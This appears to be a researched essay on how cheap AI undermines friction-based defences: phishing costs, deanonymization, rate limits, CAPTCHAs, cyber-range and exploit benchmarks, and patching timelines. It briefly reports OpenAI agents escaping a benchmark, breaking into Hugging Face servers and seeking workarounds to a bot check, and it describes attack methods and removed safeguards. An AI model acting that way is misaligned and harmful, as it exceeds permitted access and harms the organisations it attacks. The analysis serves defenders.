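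At 2025 prices, reading everything this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or a few tens of dollars per mailbox. A simpler search for passwords cost $60 to $100 for the whole collection and found over 600, at least 95% of them genuine. A conventional tool costing $1.50 found about half as many and made more mistakes.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for flaws in 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each, which neither criminals nor honest researchers usually examine. The model reported problems in 54, and the team confirmed 19, three of them serious. The search cost $270, not counting the human effort of checking the reports. They concluded that the search would not have been profitable, because even at companies with millions of users, flaws of this type earn an average reward of only about $500. They expected falling prices to change that. A small model available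 at the time already found passwords more accurately than GPT-4 had at its launch, at a hundredth of the price.

In another test, a model that controlled a customer's banking page filled in the forms for a $500 transfer, at a cost of $3. The real bank asks the customer to confirm any payment to a new recipient on a second device or channel, which would have stopped the theft however cheap the model was. By contrast, a defence designed for attackers' old way of making money may be useless against the new one, even if it still works as intended. Backups, for example, offer no protection against blackmail.

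### What Irregular's cost figures measured

Irregular's claim that a 50-person company can no longer count on attackers ignoring it depends on how cheap a break-in has become. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* and Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* describe a test the two security companies ran together. According to the technology news site CTech, the companies built ten systems with flaws modelled on real incidents, and an experienced human researcher solved each one first. AI agents then broke into nine of the ten when given a specific target. Model use cost less than $1 per success on some of the nine and $1 to $10 on others.

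That price covers finding and exploiting a flaw that the testers knew was there. Both companies note that it excludes building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying any supervisors. They chose cost per success because it suits attackers who can try many systems and repeat their attempts without consequence, though not every real target allows this. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) reports that performance fell and costs doubled under more realistic conditions.

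These figures are not enough to support Fortune's conclusion that criminals no longer need to choose their targets carefully. If one small company in a hundred had such a flaw, and each fruitless search cost $10, finding a vulnerable company would cost about $1,000, and the break-in would have to bring in more than that. Many small companies might be worth that much to a criminal, but the test did not measure how many are vulnerable or what an intruder could earn from them.

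### Practical obscurity

Many people who write online under a false name have already revealed enough to be identified. Over the years they have mentioned a city, an employer, a degree and a few hobbies, which together fit only one person. They have stayed anonymous because nobody took the trouble to put the clues together. This protection, called practical obscurity, is a form of friction, since every clue is public. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the assumption that identifying people is possible in theory but too costly to do widely.

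To measure how much protection anonymity still gives, researchers took 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person behind each summary, a task that might have taken a human investigator hours. It named 226 people correctly, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each search cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

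These people had not tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say most anonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. People who write more are also much easier to identify. In a second test, they split Reddit users' discussions of films into two sets and tried to match each user across the sets, accepting one wrong match in ten. They linked 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

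Older methods could already identify people from structured data. In the 2000s, researchers identified anonymous Netflix customers by comparing their film ratings with public ones. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) revisited that problem with very few ratings per person, and AI agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a classical method. The difference is far greater with ordinary writing. Lermen and colleagues tried to find the owners of LinkedIn profiles among 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With 99% of answers correct, their AI method found 45.1% of them, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. Practical obscurity therefore protected ordinary writing, which is most of what people post, far better than it protected film ratings.

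Removing names does not restore the protection. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had revealed their identities on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, and asked 15 configurations of AI models to identify the people. The best five succeeded about 48% of the time. The researchers then masked all the names in a sample of the interviews that models could identify, and 85.3% were still identified by at least one model. When the six strongest configurations with web search expressed high confidence in an answer, they were right 89% to 97% of the time, so a snooper could discard most of the mistakes without checking them.

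People who answer questions about themselves in public are unusually easy to identify. Wen and Li also searched 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, and could verify only 43 matches (3.4%). Most of the interviewees may therefore still be safe, although nobody outside Anthropic can check how many matches the search missed. But a low success rate matters less when each attempt is cheap. At the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues paid, trying all 1,250 would cost at most $5,000, or about $116 for each person identified, and the snooper would not need to know in advance which people could be identified.

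Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk access to their users' posts, which would at least slow this kind of search. They doubt that AI companies can prevent such searches, because each step looks like innocent summarising, searching or ranking.

### Criminals still have to cash out

One objection is that criminals have always had enough victims but lack ways to turn access into money they can keep, which cheaper emails do not provide. The way romance-baiting gangs work partly supports this. Senior staff take over each victim for the final stage, because a mistake then could waste weeks of work. The 13% of staff who do not befriend victims handle this stage, along with management, money laundering and the technical systems. If a model did everyone else's work for free, and all staff cost the same, the gang's labour costs would fall about eightfold. But if the senior staff were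 already busy, the gang could not rob more people, though it could give the senior staff richer victims.

This limit is tightest for stolen bank passwords, because thieves need money mules to get the money out. In romance-baiting scams, victims send the money themselves, as cryptocurrency. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion through accounts linked to such scams in four years. Blackmail victims also send the money themselves. The limit therefore protects bank accounts better than it protects private letters and photographs, which criminals can use for blackmail.

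It doesn't apply to people who are not after money. A stalker looking for a former partner wants a name and address, and so does a government looking for the author of an anonymous post. For them, the search is most of the work, and it now costs a few dollars.

### Whether criminals have changed their targets

If attackers need less effort to study each target, the range of victims should change, but phishing statistics are a poor guide to whether it has. The FBI counts complaints, while other reports count confirmed breaches or individual phishing attacks. Francia and colleagues conclude that these sources cannot reliably show whether phishing is becoming more or less targeted. *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from the security vendor Sophos, finds that AI is speeding up familiar attacks and that evidence of entirely new kinds remains limited. This doesn't settle whether the range of victims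 is changing, because a familiar attack on a new class of victim would not count as a new kind.

Spear phishing made up only 0.1% of phishing emails but played a part in 66% of data breaches, according to Barracuda Networks, a security company that Czybik and colleagues cite. We would expect such a small share if personalised emails worked well but took too much labour to send to everybody. At three cents an email, labour no longer explains the small share, so it should rise steeply if criminals adopt the method. If it stays near 0.1%, something other than labour was probably limiting it, most likely the difficulty of cashing out.

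## Rate limits, lockouts and tests for telling people from machines

Rate limits and lockouts still work against machines, as TrustedSec points out, because being able to make many attempts is of little use when a website accepts only a few. They fail when an attacker can easily get more of whatever the limit counts.

### What a rate limit counts

| What the limit counts | How an attacker gets more tries |
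|---|---|
| Tries per browser session | Open another session, which is free |
| Tries per network address | Rent more addresses, including those of ordinary homes |
| Tries per device | Buy more devices, or write software that imitates them |
| Tries per payment card | Buy stolen card numbers |
| Tries per victim's account | Move on to another victim |

Suppose a website lets people log in with a random six-digit code and allows five tries per account. The chance of getting into any particular account is five in a million, however clever the attacker, because a random code has no pattern to find. But if the attacker makes five guesses at each of a million accounts, the expected number of break-ins is five, and the chance of at least one is

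1 − (1 − 0.000005)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.3%

The limit protects a customer very well against a stalker who wants that person's messages, but it does very little to stop a thief who will take any of the million customers' accounts. Two more digits would reduce the thief's chance of getting into at least one account to about 5%, though everyone would have to type a little more.

The website could also count wrong codes across all its accounts. Five million in a day would be easy to notice. Spread over a year, they would come to fewer than 14,000 a day, which could pass for ordinary typing mistakes on a large website. Few people would run a campaign for a year to get into five accounts, but a program can do it unattended.

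A limit on guesses can be almost useless if it counts the wrong thing. In 2024 the security company Oasis reported such a mistake in Microsoft's login system. After entering the right email address and password, a user had to type a six-digit code from an app. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Microsoft allowed ten wrong codes per session, but Oasis could rapidly open new sessions and keep guessing. Each code worked for about three minutes. SC Media's *Critical AuthQuake bug lets attackers bypass Microsoft MFA* reports that Oasis had a 3% chance of guessing the code in that time, which implies about 30,000 guesses. After 24 rounds, or roughly 70 minutes, the chance passed 50%.

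Microsoft then added a stricter limit without changing the length of the code. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the limit lasts about half a day once it takes effect. If it allowed ten guesses every half day, an attacker would need about 95 years to reach the same 50%. The attack did not need AI, but AI agents that try every route into a system seem well suited to finding mistakes like this, such as a limit that covers the main login page but not the one for an old mobile app.

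The strongest limits count something the attacker can't get more of. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's standard for logging in, cover PINs that unlock a secret key stored on a phone or security key. After at most ten wrong PINs in a row, the device must stop working as a way to log in. A thief who steals one device has ten chances in a million of guessing a random six-digit PIN. The limit also protects against guessing spread across many people, because the thief would have to steal a million devices to try a million people's PINs.

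### Lockouts and guessable passwords

Anyone who knows a person's username can lock them out by entering wrong passwords on purpose, and a program can do this to every customer of a bank. Most automatic lockouts are therefore temporary, according to CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, which reproduces official US guidance. But an attacker can wait for a temporary lockout to end and then guess again. At five guesses a day, an attacker can make 1,825 in a year, which may be enough to find a password that a person made up, though it gives only a 0.18% chance of finding a random six-digit code.

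People choose passwords in predictable ways, so better guesses raise an attacker's chances without exceeding the limit on guesses. Researchers usually measure how often an attacker succeeds within 100 guesses. *Pass2Edit* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that an earlier US guideline allowed this number. It also reports that 65% of top websites use rate limits, lockouts or similar measures.

Language models have made password guessing more accurate. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (Zou, An and Wang, 2025) adapted open models to the task and tested them on real passwords from 11 datasets. Given personal information about each user, the system guessed the passwords of 12.5% to 31.6% of ordinary users within 100 tries, depending on the dataset. That was 15% to 46% better than the best earlier method. By comparison, 100 guesses at a random six-digit code would succeed 0.01%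 of the time.

A password leaked from another website also helps an attacker. Studies cited in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) found that between 20% and 59% of users reuse passwords exactly, and the attacker needs only one guess for those users. Li and Wang studied users who alter their passwords between sites. Someone whose password was "Shark0301" might choose "shark03" elsewhere, which earlier programs could guess, or "Bear03", which they tended to miss. Li and Wang's system looks up how other people with similar habits altered their passwords. Within 100 guesses, it found the new password of 25.4% of ordinary users and 10.3% of security-conscious ones, on average 18% better than the two best earlier systems.

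Much of this success comes from leaked passwords rather than general intelligence. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) finds that language models without specialised training are poor at cracking passwords. Their guesses are plausible as language but do not reflect people's habits in choosing passwords. Older tools take those habits directly from real examples. General-purpose models may be more useful for researching the victim beforehand. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a model could collect facts about the victim from social media and pass them to a specialised guesser. Older tools could already turn details such as a name and hobbies into a list of guesses, but a person had to find those details first.

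A better guessing model doesn't help against a random password. Twelve random letters and digits have about 3 × 10^21 possibilities, so 100 guesses are useless. A rate limit is therefore nearly a hard barrier for an individual account protected by a random secret. If somebody made the password up, the limit only slows attackers, and it is becoming less effective.

### CAPTCHAs and the price of solving them

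Websites also need to limit people who have no account yet, such as someone opening thousands of accounts to send spam. CAPTCHAs try to do this by making every attempt take up a person's time. Luis von Ahn and three colleagues introduced the idea in a 2003 paper, *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*. The tests relied on tasks that computers could not yet do, so progress in AI was bound to threaten them.

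Early CAPTCHAs required people to read distorted text. Once software could read it, designers turned to pictures. In Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service, the visitor sees a grid of images and has to select, for example, every square with a bus. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) recount in *Robot Visions* that by 2016 researchers could solve 70.8% of these puzzles automatically, in 19 seconds each.

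Even before software improved, attackers could buy solutions to these puzzles from services that use human workers, software or both. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these services, which charged between 10 cents and $5 per thousand solutions. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2, the puzzle-based version, in every one of 100 trials. Some took 4 to 11 seconds, which suggests software, while others took 40 to 90 seconds, which is consistent with human workers or a real browser.

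CAPTCHAs have therefore acted as a small charge per attempt, which stops attacks that earn less than the charge. Suppose a criminal is testing stolen passwords, one in a thousand still works, and each account sells for $1. A thousand attempts then bring in $1 on average. If solving the CAPTCHAs costs $2 per thousand, the criminal loses money. At the cheapest service's price of 10 cents per thousand, the criminal makes a profit. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 groups that test stolen passwords, which found that 65% of attacks used both solving services and rented home internet addresses.

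AI has now removed most of the remaining cost of passing these tests. Sivakorn and Gottlieb passed 92.6% of 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions using free image-recognition models on an ordinary laptop. In separate tests on saved puzzles, the models solved only 58% of one type and 43.5% of the other. They probably did so much better in live sessions because reCAPTCHA's limit on attempts is too loose, and it offers another puzzle after a wrong answer. A solver that is right half the time will get at least one of four puzzles right 94% of the time.

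Sivakorn and Gottlieb also beat reCAPTCHA without writing any code, by giving an AI assistant instructions in plain English. An attacker no longer needs to know how to build a solver or where to buy one.

### Harder puzzles

Other puzzles have held up better. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 modern types, and every agent did much worse than people, who solved 93.3%. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten other types. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of the puzzles, and 62% on harder versions of five of the types. The two tests used different puzzles, so comparing them does not give an exact measure of a year's progress, but a 90% success rate is far too high for a defence that an attacker can try repeatedly.

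A determined attacker may also be able to solve more CAPTCHAs than general-purpose models can. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) describes an open model that solved 39.3% of a set of CAPTCHAs before specialised training and 84.2% afterwards. GPT-5.4, a much more capable model in general, solved 56.8%. In *CaptchaAgent*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) improved results without a stronger model. They made the agent list the objects in the picture and how they relate before acting. Exact counting, judging shapes and distances, and doing steps in the right order still caused many failures. Designers can build puzzles around those weaknesses, but the weaknesses may not last.

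Puzzles are harder for AI agents when the site also checks how they solve them. Song and colleagues reran eight of their ten puzzle types, accepting a correct answer only if the agent's clicks and drags fitted the intended way of solving the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 23.8%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 45%. But these agents had not been trained to move a mouse like a person. Ousat and colleagues cite older work in which, in a simplified setting, software learned mouse movements well enough to earn a passing score from Google 97.4% of the time.

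Harder puzzles also shut out people. If the 93.3% success rate in *Open CaptchaWorld* is typical, people already fail about one modern puzzle in 15. Sivakorn and Gottlieb note that even simple puzzles make a significant share of visitors give up. People with poor eyesight or unsteady hands presumably have the most trouble. A website can make its puzzles harder only until it loses too many customers, but AI models can keep improving past that point.

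### Scores instead of puzzles

Many websites have stopped showing a puzzle to every visitor. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score between 0 and 1 based on the visitor's behaviour, browser and history, and the website's owner chooses what score to require. Ousat and colleagues found one of four common bot checks on nearly 36,000 popular websites, about two-thirds of which used v3.

The solving services passed the test only 23% of the time on average, and the best service passed 63% of the time. A solution produced on a service's own computers lacks the history of a trusted visitor.

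An AI agent can use a browser that has that history. Ousat and colleagues ran four agents with several versions of Chrome. When an agent used a newly created Google account, v3 scored it 0.1 and rejected it every time. When it used an account that someone had used normally for a long time, along with the accumulated browser data, successful runs scored between 0.7 and 1.0. The few runs that failed did so because the agent filled in the form incorrectly. Neither the agent's intelligence nor the way it typed or clicked affected the score.

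The attacker then pays once for a trusted account instead of paying for each attempt. A $50 account that lasts for 1,000 logins costs 5 cents per login, and one that lasts for 100,000 costs a twentieth of a cent. Nobody knows how long an account would last in a real campaign. Ousat and colleagues made hundreds of attempts, all on websites they ran themselves. A criminal would use an account far more often, on other people's websites, and it might soon lose its good reputation. Google's best defence may be to limit how much use it accepts from one account.

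A check on where requests came from stopped some capable AI agents in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents tried to open accounts at Hugging Face during the intrusion there. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. OpenAI told METR that it had not observed any agent succeed in creating an account.

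That was a success for an ordinary bot check, since the same agents broke into the company's servers the next day. But they started looking for workarounds, and one had already found working credentials, exposed on the Internet, for existing Hugging Face accounts. An attacker who rents home internet addresses would also look less suspicious than one connecting from an AI company.

### What could replace the puzzles

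A replacement for tests that tell people from machines can require visitors to supply something that is hard to obtain in bulk, whether or not they are human. The options differ in what they require and in which legitimate users they burden.

Proof of work requires computing time. The website sends the visitor's browser a random string. The browser then tries different numbers, using a standard function to scramble each one together with the string, until a result starts with, say, 20 zeros in binary. This takes about a million tries on average, but the website can check the answer with one. A phone that makes a million tries a second needs about a second, and its owner may not notice.

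Proof of work adds little to an attacker's costs because computing is cheap. If an attacker pays 5 cents an hour for a processor, a second of work costs about a thousandth of a cent. To cost as much as a CAPTCHA solution bought at $2 per thousand, the puzzle would have to keep that processor busy for nearly two and a half minutes. An old phone would take much longer and drain its battery, so the puzzle is hardest on people with the worst devices. It also adds little to the cost of using an AI agent. In Ousat and colleagues' tests, an agent took roughly 1 to 3.5 minutes to log in and used thousands of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). Proof of work is better suited to slowing simple programs that make millions of requests.

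In device attestation, a chip in the phone or computer holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about the device, such as that it is a real phone running unmodified software. Ousat and colleagues recommend this approach because an attacker can copy a trusted browser profile to another machine but can't easily copy the chip. If a website allowed three accounts per phone and a used phone cost $50, an attacker who wanted a million accounts would need over 333,000 phones, which would cost nearly $17 million.

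An AI agent can still operate a genuine phone, so attestation limits the number of machines but doesn't show that a person is using them. Some security keys also require a touch for each login. NIST recommends this kind of deliberate action partly because it prevents malicious software from using someone's key without their knowledge. Attestation burdens people whose devices are old, shared or running software their manufacturer hasn't approved. It also gives manufacturers a say in who can use a website.

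Identity checks require proof of legal identity, usually a document and a picture of the visitor's face. They make false accounts much harder to create, since each one needs a stolen or forged identity, but fakes can get through. NIST requires face recognition systems used at login to check for fakes, and recommends that they accept fewer than 7% of them in testing. If a system accepted 7% and each try were independent, an attacker with ten tries would succeed about half the time. NIST accepts biometrics only together with a physical device, and rules out voice comparison.

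People without identity documents cannot pass an identity check, and everyone else has to trust the website with a copy of theirs. People who write under a false name lose the most, because a leak or a court order could reveal who they are. A website that used identity checks to keep out machines would reduce its users' anonymity, which AI has already made harder to keep.

Personhood credentials are meant to avoid that loss. A government or another trusted organisation would check that an applicant is a real person without an existing credential before issuing one. The holder could then prove to a website that they are a person without revealing who they are. Each website would see a different code number for the holder, but it would see the same number every time they returned, so it could limit each person to one account and ban anyone who misused theirs.

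To open a million accounts, an attacker would then need the credentials of a million people. Some people would sell or lend theirs, so the protection depends on what they would charge. If the price were $20, a million accounts would cost $20 million, which would stop most spam but not necessarily a government trying to influence an election. Honest users would have to enrol, perhaps in person, and would need a way to recover a lost credential. A mistaken ban would be much more serious than it is today, because the person could not open another account.

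A credential also would not show who is using it, since its owner could give it to an AI agent. This may be an advantage, because more and more people want agents to book their travel or fill in their forms, and a test that blocks every machine blocks those agents too. If each person were limited to one account, a website could let agents in and still hold the credential's owner to the same number of tries as everyone else.

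## The small number of skilled attackers and the time they need

Many organisations have flaws that a good hacker could find in a day or two, and have stayed safe because few good hackers looked. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten security professionals to search a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The university scanned for known flaws every month, ran firewalls on its machines and had strict rules about installing fixes. Each professional had a student's account and up to ten hours to work. Each found at least one critical flaw, the kind that gives an intruder an administrator's control of a machine.

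Together, the ten experts found 49 flaws. Most of the experts found the same two, but most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people. A few more people with the same expertise would probably have found more.

The shortage of experts also gave defenders time to install fixes. When a software maker releases a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions to see roughly where the flaw was. An attacker still has to work out which input reaches the flaw, turn the resulting error into control of the program, and get past the machine's other defences. For Linux flaws, this used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, so a company that installed fixes once a month had often installed the fix before attackers had a working attack.

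### What the AI Security Institute measured

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In its shorter tests, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded on these tasks 73% of the time.

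Taking over a company's network requires dozens of such steps in the right order, so the Institute also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to controlling all of it, and the Institute estimates a person would need 20 hours. A model starts with network access and may use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, and it averaged 22 steps across its attempts.

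Two later models have beaten a much harder network, Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The earlier networks contained a weak path for the model to find. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had stronger controls and no planted route, and that the models found ways in that its builders had not intended.

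| Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (includes industrial control systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

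Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, while its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Hutchins had argued that a criminal could hire people for the same money, based on his estimate that a success on the easier network cost at least $8,000. That argument no longer holds for tests like these.

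An expert who works 2,000 hours a year could take over at most 100 networks like The Last Ones in that time. One copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, at its median speed on the harder network, could take over about 570 a year, and an attacker can run many copies. Money then becomes the limit, since taking over 10,000 such networks would cost about $1.7 million.

The AI Security Institute also tracks the longest tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time an expert needs. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, but the Institute cannot say by how much because its tasks are too short. Six of the tasks take experts more than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every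 attempt, with a deliberately low token limit.

### Networks without guards

The Institute notes that the ranges it used in the spring had no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy was better protected but also had no active defenders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the Institute had switched off the safeguards against misuse.

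Models may be improving much faster at breaking in than at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rates in simulated network attacks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. They rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion tasks. GPT-6 Astra beat Zero Energy, which followed many recommended practices, but failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets, so "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of defences.

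A company whose staff would notice an intruder and act in time is therefore better protected than the Institute's figures imply. But many small organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, or at all, so an undefended test network may be a fairly realistic model of theirs.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can turn a known flaw into a working attack, the step that used to give defenders time. OpenAI's agents were taking this test when they escaped in July 2026. It contains 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It then has two hours to run code that the system should not let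 it run.

With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Successful runs took just under an hour on average. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt, so each working exploit cost about $260, including failed attempts.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful runs with the defences on. One defence loads a program at random places in memory, so the attacker does not know where anything is.

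| Model | Exploits without defences | Exploits with defences | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 71% |

The defences stopped most of each model's exploits, and all of those by four weaker models not shown in the table. But the share they stopped fell as the models improved, as we would expect of defences that rely on friction. One way agents got round the random memory layout was to overwrite only part of an address and try the few remaining possibilities. Human experts have long used such tricks, but each flaw needs its own version, which took an expert time to work out.

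The counts probably understate what an attacker could do. Each model had one attempt per flaw, and when Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours instead of two, it was still adding exploits at the end. The scoring also rejects any exploit that uses a different flaw from the assigned one, though it would be just as useful to an attacker. GPT-5.5 produced 90 such exploits and Mythos Preview 69, sometimes after abandoning the assigned flaw as useless and searching the program for another.

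### Agents against professionals

Lin and colleagues also tested AI agents on the university's network, with the same computer setup as the professionals. Most of the existing agents did badly. Two refused the task, one got stuck surveying the network, and others stopped early after reporting what an ordinary scanning program would find. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, did much better using models of the same generation. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a list of tasks and assigns each promising lead to another agent, with up to eight working at once, and a separate module checks their findings before submitting them.

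Lin and colleagues scored each participant on the severity and technical difficulty of their findings. A version of ARTEMIS that combined several companies' models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid, and it cost $59 an hour, about as much as a professional. A version that used only GPT-5 cost $18 an hour and outscored five of the ten professionals, though nearly half of its reports were wrong.

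Some of the agents' advantage came from following up every lead. One professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS sent an agent to each lead as it appeared. Another server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers could not open its page. The professionals gave up on it, but ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in. However, ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw that eight of the professionals found, because reaching it required a graphical interface. Given hints, ARTEMIS found all four of the missed flaws that the researchers tested, so it was worse at noticing weaknesses than at exploiting them.

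Ten people are too few for firm conclusions. The university's staff also knew about the trial and allowed suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. On the other hand, the agents used models from 2025, which could not have come close to solving Zero Energy.

### How long a fix can wait

Attackers were getting faster before AI models were good at writing exploits. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on over 500,000 hours of break-in investigations by the security company Mandiant in 2025. The average time to exploit was minus seven days, according to PT Security's summary, *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), which means attackers were typically using a flaw a week before the fix or the public announcement. Exploits were the most common way in and started 32% of the intrusions.

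Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly published serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. That is still a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of flaws published each year. Both companies' figures cover only the flaws that attackers chose to use. System owners could take as long as they liked to install fixes for most of the others, because nobody with the necessary skill thought those flaws worth the effort.

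AI threatens that larger group. Few organisations can install every fix at once, so many start with the flaws that attackers are already using. This works less well when an exploit for one of the other flaws may cost a few hundred dollars.

To see how faster exploits affect a company that installs fixes on set dates, suppose that fixes come out at random times and attackers start work as soon as each one appears. The table shows how long, on average, a working exploit would exist before the company installed the fix.

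| Time to write the exploit | Company patches monthly | Weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.4 days | None | None |
| 1 day | 14 days | 2.6 days | None |
| 6 hours | 14.8 days | 3.3 days | 7 hours |

Monthly patching was tolerable when an exploit took three weeks to develop. When it takes one day, a company that patches monthly is exposed for ten times as long. Shortening that day to six hours adds little exposure, so such a company has already lost most of the protection that attackers' slowness gave it. No patching schedule helps with the flaws that make Mandiant's average negative, because attackers use them before a fix exists.

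After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that their risks had changed. The Centre wants them to connect fewer systems to the Internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Connecting fewer systems may be easier. Companies test fixes before installing them because a fix sometimes breaks the software, and they now have far more fixes to test. Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that large technology companies are fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux project fixed more than a thousand in one month.

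Faster discovery also undermines the usual way of reporting flaws. A researcher who finds one typically tells the product's maker privately and waits 90 days before publishing the details. That is reasonable if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody else has a 0.1% chance of finding it each day, or about 9% over 90 days. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the 90-day chance is about 60%, and the maker would have to release a fix within nine days to get back to 9%.

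The real chance must vary widely between flaws, as the professionals' results at the university suggest. But attackers who use similar models may tend to exploit the same flaws. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which come from rival companies, had 91 ExploitGym successes in common. Shortening the deadline can also harm users, because a maker that misses it leaves them with a published flaw and no fix.

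### Who can get the skill

AI companies can keep this skill from most of their customers. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it took any action in 88% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. But such filters work only while the company controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody monitors it.

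The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that in mid-2026 the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

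In December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new networks with stronger security. Kimi, a Chinese model that has been free to download since November, performed about as well as Mythos, which Anthropic released in June. Neither could complete the Institute's hardest network. If downloadable models continue to trail by four to seven months, people will be able to download one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027.

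### AI in real break-ins

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. If a shortage of skilled staff limited the group's size, the same people could now run five to ten times as many campaigns. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions a later case, in which suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country by mid-August 2026.

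Less exclusive groups have followed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine security-testing software with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC adds that they exploit no new weaknesses, and that their tools offer only what a typical attacker could already get. AI seems to give these attackers labour, speed and persistence more than rare knowledge.

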